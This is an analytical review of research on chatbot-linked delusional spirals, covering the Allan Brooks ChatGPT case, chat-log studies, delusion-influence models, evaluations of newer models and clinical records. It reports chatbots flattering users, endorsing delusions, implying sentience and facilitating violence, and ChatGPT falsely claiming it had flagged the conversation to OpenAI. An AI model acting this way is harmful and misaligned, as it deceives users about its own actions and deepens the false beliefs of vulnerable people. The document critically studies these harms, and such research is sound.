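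Hill and Freedman conclude that Gemini recognized the delusion because Brooks presented the whole scenario in his first message, instead of building it up piece by piece. That fits Dohnány and colleagues' view that a chatbot's replies depend on the history of the conversation. But Brooks also asked Gemini to assess the story, whereas in the excerpt about not eating he was celebrating it. A better test would ask the same chatbot the same question with and without the earlier messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who reported spirals, and found that the chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations.

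At the end of an ARG, the designers explain what they did. ChatGPT's confession looked similar, but it was no more reliable than its earlier claims. When Brooks asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the session, though it had no way to send a report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole conversation, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it might be true, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

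The Tech Justice Law Project complaint cites the confession as a sign that OpenAI and its product were aware of what Brooks was going through, but the confession is poor evidence of that. Brooks had accused the chatbot of deceiving him, so it was likely to apologize whether or not anyone at OpenAI knew.

### Affirmative narration

Roine and colleagues, who are literary scholars, read the published excerpts as a story with two tellers. They call the chatbot's way of telling it "affirmative narration" because it moves the story forward by affirming the user. They also look for "masterplots", familiar story templates that come with roles for the characters.

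Roine and colleagues find three stories in Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. When he worried about his lack of education, ChatGPT told the story of the lone inventor. When he asked for proof, the conversation became a techno-thriller in which he had to save the world's computers. When the authorities didn't answer, it became a conspiracy tale about why the truth was staying hidden. Brooks was the hero of each story, and ChatGPT was his loyal and superhumanly skilled helper. Roine and colleagues argue that the role of lonely hero cut him off from other people and made him more dependent on ChatGPT.

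None of these plots reached its end. Nobody celebrated the breakthrough, averted the disaster or exposed the conspiracy. Roine and colleagues point out that storytellers usually look back at some point and explain what the events meant. Brooks had no such moment until he stepped outside the conversation, so he had little chance to view it critically while he was in it.

In improv, "yes, and" is the rule of accepting a partner's offer and building on it. Roine and colleagues call the chatbot's version "yes, and yes", because it validates the user at every stage. Adler's measurements give this some support. He ran OpenAI's classifiers on one of Brooks's chats, and they flagged 83% of its more than 200 replies for excessive validation and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. The rates varied between chats, so this one may not be typical.

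The three masterplots describe the main turns of the story well, but Roine and colleagues overstate how regularly they appeared. They write that ChatGPT introduced a new one whenever Brooks wanted a reality check. He asked for more than 50 checks, and they identify only three masterplots, so most of the replies must have defended the story he was already in, as the denial on May 13 did.

They also argue that the templates serve to keep the user coming back. This may be true, but a transcript can't show it. In films and novels, a hero's doubts often come just before a new revelation, so a program that predicts likely text might produce such twists without any training to hold people's attention. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested both explanations to the newspaper. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company wants users to return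 regularly but not to spend hours in the chat.

### Bleed and the "containment logs"

Players of live action role-playing games call it "bleed" when a character's feelings carry over into the player's own life. Roine and colleagues apply the word to Kevin Roose, whose questions about Alice, Bob and Carol led Bing's chatbot to invent a small conspiracy. Later in that conversation the chatbot declared its love for him, and although Roose was a technology journalist, he came away deeply unsettled. When he asked it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake, it returned to plain, unemotional answers. Role-players use safe words and debriefings to limit bleed, while ChatGPT had a line of small print under each conversation, "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

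The term "bleed" fits Roose better than Brooks. A role-player who experiences bleed knows that the character is fictional, but the feelings continue after the scene ends. McGonigal thinks ARG players perform belief, but Brooks was not performing. Roine and colleagues acknowledge that most of the users they discuss did not experience their conversations as role-play, so bleed may describe how those users felt but doesn't explain why they believed.

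A chatbot can also label its own fiction as fiction, though sometimes too late. In July 2025, the investor Geoff Lewis posted screenshots of ChatGPT replies that looked like confidential records of a secret system. In Futurism's *Down the Rabbit Hole*, Tangermann compares the replies to the SCP Foundation, an online collection of horror stories written as secret scientific reports.

A social media user called David RSD asked ChatGPT about a file number from Lewis's posts. ChatGPT answered that no such archive was publicly known and that the number might come from a hoax or an internet horror story. David RSD then pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of his prompts. ChatGPT responded with its own log, which it described as sealed under a "Model Integrity Safeguard Act". No such act seems to exist, and nothing in the log marked it as fiction. ChatGPT mentioned "ARG aesthetics" only afterwards,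 in response to skeptical questions.

Lewis invited doubters to prompt ChatGPT themselves. Futurism did so and easily obtained similar "containment logs". This shows only that similar prompts produce similar text, though a believer might take it as independent confirmation.

Skeptical questions worked for the tester, who was only a few queries into the fiction. Brooks asked much the same thing after a week and got a denial. The conversations also differed in subject and wording, so their length may not explain the different results.

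### Where the comparison with games holds

| Feature | Alternate reality game | Brooks's conversation | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on a guess | Designers write players' theories into the plot | ChatGPT named and extended Brooks's ideas | Yes |
| Tasks in the real world | Players go to places the designers have prepared | Brooks contacted real agencies | Partly; nobody had prepared a response |
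| Reading silence as a sign | Players see meaning in a stranger's silence | ChatGPT explained unanswered messages as proof of importance | Yes |
| An author with a solution | Designers know the answer and can steer | Neither side had an answer to steer towards | No |
| A community | Thousands of players compare theories | One user, with friends who saw excerpts | Mostly no |
| Agreement to play | Most players know that it is fiction | Brooks asked, and ChatGPT denied it | No |
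| An ending | The story finishes and the designers explain it | Brooks consulted another chatbot | No |

Brooks was less isolated than the comparison might suggest. He sent a screenshot to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who replied, "You might be onto something!" Other friends got drawn in too, and ChatGPT wrote business plans that included jobs for them. Louis later compared the experience to a television series with a new development every day. But Brooks lacked people who had the same evidence and the skills to test it. When a Cloudmaker posted a theory, any other member could examine the same websites. Brooks's friends mostly saw what he sent them, and none of them seems to have known more about cryptography than he did.

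Anthony Tan, who wrote the Reboot account of spending months on a theory of morality with ChatGPT, told friends about the project but never went into detail because Tan wanted to perfect the ideas before releasing them. As a result, nobody else could object to the theory while Tan and ChatGPT were developing it.

The lack of an author matters most when something goes wrong. Berkowitz's staff could stop players who were picking up crowbars because they knew the clue was elsewhere. ChatGPT had no hidden plot to compare chronoarithmics with. It could have compared the theory with established mathematics, as Gemini in effect did, but all its earlier replies had supported the theory.

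### Selected transcripts and remembered spirals

Brooks, who now campaigns for safer chatbots, gave Hill and Freedman a full export of his conversation, and they selected the excerpts. Roine and colleagues suspect that Brooks selected them himself to advance his own views. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of the more than 3,000 pages and used AI systems to search the logs and write daily summaries. Brooks's lawyers then chose excerpts to support a lawsuit. Reporters and lawyers have reason to prefer dramatic messages, so the published excerpts may make the conversation look more eventful than it was. The newspaper's account also leaves out that ChatGPT presented signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die, which Adler mentions in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

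Even the full transcript would not show how firmly Brooks believed. Someone who asks for 50 reality checks may have serious doubts throughout, or may just like hearing the answer. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who reviewed hundreds of pages, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She noted the lost sleep and missed meals, and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the delusion had ended, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

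The transcript also can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered differently. Mehta and colleagues point out that even when replies seem to encourage a delusion, other replies might not have led to less delusional thinking, since contradicting a delusion often fails. Gemini's contradiction apparently worked quickly on Brooks, which suggests that an earlier one might have helped. But he went to Gemini because he was already looking for an outside opinion, and the same answer might have had less effect two weeks earlier.

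Tan's case ended very differently, with about three weeks in a psychiatric ward. For most of that time, Tan had new delusions involving other patients and a robotic therapy cat. Reboot's account lists several possible triggers besides ChatGPT, including days without sleep, a cannabis edible and a similar but milder earlier breakdown. Tan still gives the chatbot a central role, because the themes of the delusions came directly from the conversations. The match in themes is good evidence of where the delusions' content came from, but weaker evidence of why Tan became ill.

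Interviews can recover some of what people thought but never typed. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Many had worked with the chatbot on technical projects or sweeping theories while it praised them, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several decided that it was conscious. Some contacted outsiders or tried to obtain patents, as Brooks had thought of doing. One participant described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity", which implies that the idea began with the chatbot. Brooks's transcript shows him and the chatbot contributing more equally, and only a transcript could show who contributed what in the other cases.

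These interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and took place after the participants had left their spirals. Yang and colleagues recruited all nine from one online community of people with such experiences, and members of a community like this learn from each other how to describe what happened. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man called James still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the newspaper article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He and Brooks now moderate a support group together. The article probably helped James a lot, but it also gave him a ready-made story to fit his own experience into.

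*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Of the 102 that described delusions, 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, like Brooks's, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. A user who believes a chatbot is conscious has no equivalent of an encryption test and no obvious expert to write to, so a second opinion like Gemini's might be less effective.

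## Measurements from the chat logs of people who were harmed

The published excerpts from Allan Brooks's conversation show what a delusional spiral can look like, but reporters and lawyers chose them. Measuring how often chatbots flatter users or claim to be conscious in such conversations requires complete logs. Two studies by largely the same researchers analyze such logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, counts what users and chatbots wrote. Mehta and colleagues use the same logs to estimate how each side influenced the other.

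### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization, and journalists referred a few. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

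The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. That makes sense for a study of delusional spirals, but it means the study can't show how many harmed users become deluded, let alone how many users in general do.

Nine of the logs include pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine include discussions of whether the AI is sentient. Six contain rituals, such as a special greeting meant to prove that the chatbot was still the same one. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

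Some of the spirals began as fiction. One participant began by using the chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This person seems to have moved from performed to sincere belief, and nobody else was taking part who might have noticed the change.

A few participants' logs contain most of the messages. The largest log accounts for nearly a third of the total and the two largest for almost half, while five participants supplied a single conversation each. To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, Moore and colleagues calculated each rate separately for every participant and then averaged the 19 rates. This makes a large difference for some behaviors. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages by this method, but in more than 20% when all chatbot messages are pooled, so they must have expressed it at a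 higher rate to the heaviest users.

### Counting with a language model

The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviors, which they call codes, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model look for them. The model was given each message with the three before it, and scored how well the message fitted a code on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7, or 9 for some codes, counted as a match.

To check the results, people labeled 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's labels. The model had labeled half of these messages as matches. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. It missed 8 matches and labeled 116 messages as matches that the raters rejected. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, by amounts that vary widely between codes.

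| Chatbot behavior | Share of chatbot messages | Matches in the test that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Mystical or metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Claims of grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Reflective summaries | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claiming or implying sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

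A claim of grand significance tells users that they or their ideas have historic or cosmic importance. The three human raters confirmed fewer than a third of the model's matches, and they did not unanimously call any message a match. If the same share held across all the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few to support a corrected figure, but enough to suggest that 37.5% is an upper estimate. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

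Reflective summaries restate what the user has just written. Praise was far more common than these summaries in Moore and colleagues' table, although they call the summaries the most common form of sycophancy in the logs. Restating a point is also a normal way to show understanding, so counting it as sycophancy is debatable.

The paper contradicts itself in three other places. The introduction gives the share of chatbot messages that are sycophantic as more than 80%, but a figure caption and the project's summary give it as more than 70%. The tables list only the separate behaviors, so they don't show which total is right. Praise alone accounts for 65%, so either total is possible, and "more than 70%" is safer to quote.

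Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper's text gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, but a figure and the project summary give 33.3%. The same figure shows that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the text probably uses that number by mistake. The 33.3% is still unreliable, because only two participants sent more than four messages expressing violent thoughts, and in the test, human raters confirmed just 3 of the 10 replies that the model had labeled as facilitating violence.

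All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot according to one passage, but only 15 according to another. The table shows that the lower number counts only users who did so in at least five messages. The other four may have done so once or twice, or the model may have misclassified their messages.

Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusion. This category is very broad and includes mystical language and chatbots overstating what they can do. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages. In most of their messages, then, even these users were writing about something else, or at least not stating the belief outright.

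The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody has applied the same 28 codes to the chats of people who talked to chatbots for just as long and came to no harm. If chatbots also praised those people in about 65% of messages, praise alone could not explain why only some users were harmed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their codes as a description of what happened to the harmed users, not as a test for delusional conversations.

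### Romance, claimed sentience and longer conversations

Some behaviors were more common in long conversations. For each message, Moore and colleagues counted how many more followed in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative point. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, they continued more than 50% longer. Claims of grand significance and overstated abilities also predicted longer conversations.

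Romance may keep people talking, but this analysis can't show whether it made the conversations long or whether people become romantic in conversations that are already long. The analysis compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations. A message halfway through a conversation always has about as many messages after it as before it, so this is much the same as comparing long conversations with short ones. The analysis also doesn't remove differences between participants, and the heaviest users had more than their share of romance, so part of the result may come from a few people who happened to have both romantic and long conversations.

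The order of messages is a little more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. Users endorsed fewer delusions than usual just after expressing romantic interest. This fits the researchers' impression from reading the logs that there were two groups of users, one in love with the chatbot and the other who believed they were making fantastic discoveries with it.

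### Four paths of influence

Dohnány and colleagues argued that users and chatbots amplify each other's beliefs. Two consecutive messages aren't enough to show this, because a user who endorses a delusion right after the chatbot does may be responding to the chatbot or continuing an earlier train of thought. Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model to separate these possibilities. It uses only the order of the messages and a yes-or-no label for whether each one endorses a delusion.

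The model has four paths of influence, because a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can affect the later messages of both. Each delusional message gives a push along two of these paths, which then fades.

The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The advantage of log-odds is that influences from several sources can simply be added up. With the average values that Mehta and colleagues estimated, the two equations are:

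log-odds that a user's message endorses a delusion = −2.98 + 1.25 × (influence from the chatbot) + 1.01 × (influence from the user's own past messages)

log-odds that a chatbot's message endorses a delusion = −2.57 + 5.68 × (influence from the user) + 1.25 × (influence from the chatbot's own past messages)

Without any influence, the probabilities are about 5% for the user and 7% for the chatbot. Each of the four influences changes from turn to turn according to the same rule:

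influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence at this speaker's previous message + new delusional messages since then)

In the model, the decay rate λ differs between paths, and a higher λ means faster fading. The half-life, the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half of the influence disappears, is 0.693 divided by λ. All influences return to zero when a new conversation starts.

| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the next message | Average influence in the logs |
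|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Users had two to three times as strong an immediate effect on chatbots as chatbots had on users. The strengths in the table differ by a factor of more than four, but this overstates the difference because, as the paper's appendix shows, the model applies one turn of fading before a message has any effect. The fourth column includes that fading. Only 22% of a user's influence is left when the chatbot next replies, which reduces the strength from 5.68 to 1.25. On the path from chatbot to user, 42% is left, which gives 0.53. A delusional message from the user therefore raises the probability that the chatbot's next message is delusional from 7% to about 21%, while one from the chatbot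 raises the user's from 5% to about 8%. By the third turn, the chatbot's effect on the user is larger than the user's effect on the chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues point out that the chatbot's influence on users varied less between participants than the users' influence on chatbots, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 2.39. Relative to the averages, though, the chatbot's influence varied slightly more. Some users may have been two or three times as responsive as others, which is quite compatible with the explanation that stresses personal susceptibility. With only 19 participants, these estimates are rough.

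### Repeated endorsements and the flywheel

The paths differ most when delusional messages come in a row. Suppose a user endorses a delusion before every chatbot reply. The first message adds 1.25 to the chatbot's log-odds, the second brings the total to 1.53, and the third brings it to 1.59. However long the user continues, the total never passes about 1.6, because each message's effect has almost disappeared before the next arrives.

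The chatbot's influence on itself starts lower than the user's but builds up, because 76% of it carries over from each turn to the next. One delusional reply adds 0.95 to the log-odds that the next reply will be delusional. After two in a row the total is 1.68, which is more than the user's messages can ever add. After five it is about 3.0, and it levels off at around 4.0.

An endless series of delusional messages from the user would, by itself, raise the chatbot's chance of endorsing the delusion from 7% to about 28%. An endless series of the chatbot's own delusional replies would raise it to about 80%, and both together would raise it to about 95%.

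This is why Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot as a flywheel, a heavy wheel that is hard to set spinning but then keeps going without much help. In their account, a user can start a delusional exchange, but the chatbot keeps it going. The chatbot's influence on itself also fades eventually, as a flywheel slows down. A rough calculation with the average values suggests that if a user stopped endorsing the delusion after a long run of delusional replies, the chatbot's own earlier replies would keep it more likely than not to endorse the delusion for about eight more replies.

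The pattern also appears in the real conversations. In a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4. The user's messages had that much influence in only 3%. One reason is that chatbots endorsed delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3%, so more of the endorsements influencing a chatbot's replies were its own.

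These results complicate the explanation that blames the chatbot's agreement. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article about the first study, describes spirals as beginning when the model affirms a person's unusual idea. Mehta and colleagues would call this the exchange between user and chatbot, which they find accounts for less of the delusional content than the chatbot's consistency with itself. A chatbot that stopped echoing users could still stay consistent with what it had already written. For example, ChatGPT defended Brooks's discovery when he suggested that it might be imaginary.

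The model probably underestimates how long influence persists, because it resets every influence at the start of a new conversation, and some participants worked hard to prevent such a reset. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then carried its old statements forward by pasting the message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way.

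### Prediction is not proof of cause

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influenced users at all by comparing their full model with a one-way version that leaves out the path from chatbot to user. In the one-way version, the chatbot echoes the user's delusions but doesn't affect what the user writes. This is a strict form of the explanation that these people would have become deluded anyway.

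The full model fitted the logs significantly better than the one-way model (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three extra parameters, p far below 0.001), but with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement can produce a very large statistic. On average, the full model gave what the user actually wrote a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did. The gain could not have been very large, since most user messages were predictably not delusional. The estimated effect, a rise from 5% to 8% after one delusional reply, is a better measure of how much the chatbots mattered than the p-value, and it is modest until such replies accumulate.

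The comparison tests for Granger causality, a concept from economics. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. Despite the name, this does not prove that the first causes the second. A falling barometer helps predict a storm but does not cause it.

Something similar could happen in a chat log. Suppose a user who has slept badly becomes convinced of a theory and begins with a leading question that hints at it. The chatbot endorses the theory, and the user then states it outright. The chatbot's message helps predict the user's next one, even though the user would have written it anyway. A lasting topic can also make the chatbot falsely appear to influence itself. If a user keeps asking neutral questions about a false theory, the chatbot may endorse it repeatedly because of the questions, which will raise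 the model's estimate of self-influence.

The labels could add to the problem because the language model that assigned them could refer to the three preceding messages. A short reply such as "exactly" may count as delusional only when it follows a delusional message, so some of the apparent influence between messages could come from the labeling. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free. The labels also don't distinguish mild delusions from extreme ones, so the model measures how often delusional messages appear, not whether the ideas become more extreme.

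Mehta and colleagues accept that the evidence is not proof, and describe temporal dependence as the best available substitute for an experiment that would be unethical. Their results still make the strict one-way explanation less likely, because it could be true only if hidden causes and mislabeled messages accounted for all of the chatbot's apparent effect on users.

### GPT-4o and later models

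Experimenting on the chatbot's side of the conversation is ethical. *DelusionEval* takes stretches of up to 20 messages from the same participants' logs, has another model write the next reply, and checks that reply for the same behaviors. Because the user's words stay the same, any difference between replies must come from the model or from how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

This is useful because most of the logs come from one model. GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot messages whose model is known, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. For eight of the 19 participants, the model is unknown. Other self-selected samples also skew toward ChatGPT, though less heavily. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 68.1% of the 185 reports concerned ChatGPT, although that may largely reflect how many people use it.

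In the selected stretches, the original chatbots behaved in delusional ways in 86.2% of replies. When GPT-4o wrote new replies to the same messages, the rate was 50.3%. The researchers had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so new replies were likely to look better even if they came from the same model, and 50.3% is therefore the fairer baseline for judging later models. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 but 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the behavior is not limited to OpenAI's models.

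Giving the chatbot an additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often it had already behaved that way. Because the researchers supplied the history before the chatbot replied, this result supports the view that a conversation's history influences a chatbot.

The test may make later models look worse than they would be in practice. It always continues from the original transcript, so a model's better replies never become part of the history. If a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones as strongly as Mehta and colleagues estimate, a model that began more cautiously might have stayed more cautious.

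### How common this is in ordinary use

All of this evidence comes from people who were harmed, so it can show what happens in severe cases but not how rare those cases are. Researchers need samples of ordinary conversations to measure that, and so far these come mainly from the companies that own the chatbots.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. But the estimate covers anyone who shows such signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

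Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are delusional, and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It will flag about 600 conversations, about 500 of them by mistake. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and warns that its own estimates may change substantially.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at the chatbot's behavior as well as the user's. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on the company's Claude.ai service from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the researchers looked for "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to lead the user to form false beliefs. They rated it severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or presented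 fabricated information.

Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

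Some of the conversations closely resemble those in the logs of harmed users. In one group, users suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as evidence of a conspiracy, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy and took each confirmation as proof.

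The chatbot most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already believed, and next most often by giving falsely precise answers about things nobody could know. It rarely fabricated things outright. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation. Most conversations in which users relied on Claude for moral judgments or personal decisions did not escalate in this way, so escalation may be particular to false beliefs rather than a feature of heavy reliance on a chatbot in general. This finding is indirect because a language model derived it from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

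Every kind of problem the study measured was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This would fit the view that the person and the chatbot both contribute. But the same language model judged both the user's state and the distortion from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could easily have scored high on both.

The rates from Claude may not apply to other chatbots, whose models and users differ. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that grew slowly over many short conversations. Their rates also cannot be converted into numbers of people, because a few people probably have many severe conversations and most have none, as the uneven logs of the 19 harmed users suggest. If severe conversations were spread evenly, someone who had 20 conversations a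 week would have a severe one about every 15 months.

Users' ratings are a poor way to find these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Someone who has just accepted a false belief still thinks it is true. Users did give low ratings when they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, and that regret can come soon after sending.

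## Clinical records and prior vulnerability

Chat logs rarely show whether a person was ill before the conversation began. Psychiatric records often do, because clinicians ask about earlier episodes, drugs, sleep and family history. But these records usually contain very little of the conversation.

### Radios, televisions and chatbots

The psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that "AI psychosis" is a familiar illness, and that chatbots are just the latest technology to supply the content of delusions. In earlier decades, patients believed that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages. In each case, the patient saw meaning and intent that were not there.

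There is good evidence that delusions take some of their content from the patient's surroundings. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (2014) describes a growing number of reports of people who believed that the internet or microchips controlled them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) covers more recent cases, in which patients believed that their smartphones were reading their thoughts or that social media platforms chose posts to harass them.

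Coincidence could also account for many cases. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are roughly a tenth of the world's population. Even if it had no effect on mental health, about a tenth of the people who became psychotic would have been using it at the time. The real share is probably higher, because young adults are heavy users and the ages of 18 to 21 are peak years for the onset of psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans in that age group used generative AI for mental health advice. Some people who are becoming psychotic will tell a chatbot about their strange new ideas, and the transcripts will look alarming regardless of what the chatbot contributed.

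Illness can also come first and lead to heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks of treatment with limited success, his parents reported for the first time that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A reporter who met him then might easily have blamed the chatbot for his whole illness.

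This is a strong case, but Carlbring and Andersson do not conclude from it that chatbots are harmless. They point out that books and films do not converse, and they think a chatbot's readiness to agree makes it easier for it to collude with a delusion, which therapists learn not to do. They dispute that the illness is new but accept that the risk is real. People had delusions about radio before chatbots existed, but this doesn't show that a chatbot's agreement makes no difference.

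### Ms. A and her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood them well. Almost all the patients in older reports of internet delusions, by contrast, knew little about the technology involved. Ms. A took medication, including a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic or manic.

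The woman started using GPT-4o after a period on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother.

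Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

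Pierre and colleagues say the second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental, and they mention that the press coverage of such cases could be a moral panic. The episode does suggest that sleep loss and a stimulant could make Ms. A ill without much help from a chatbot. But by then she had already believed once that her brother was waiting for her, and that belief may not have needed another night of conversation to return. Pierre and colleagues read the logs from before her first admission and conclude that the chatbot clearly helped to form her original delusions, which a television could not have done in the same way.

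In another case, the order of events points more clearly to drug use. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking drugs. The chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which may have made his illness worse or harder to treat, but it was hardly the main cause.

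### Searching the notes of whole hospitals

Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so case reports are a poor guide to what is typical. Searching every patient's notes is less selective. A team led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Only 11 of the 38 cases involved delusions, and most of the rest involved problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to feel less lonely.

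Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what staff had written down. He is probably right, but notes can also exaggerate a chatbot's role, because a clinician who has read about chatbot delusions may blame a chatbot for an ordinary relapse. Østergaard attributes part of the increase over time to greater awareness among staff. He had also warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, so his team was testing his own prediction.

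The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), had comparison groups. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to sort 73 patients into three groups.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Neutral use, such as finding recipes | AI in a delusion, no documented chatbot use |
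|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| History of outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

The last column is the best support in these records for Carlbring and Andersson. It shows as many patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use as patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen.

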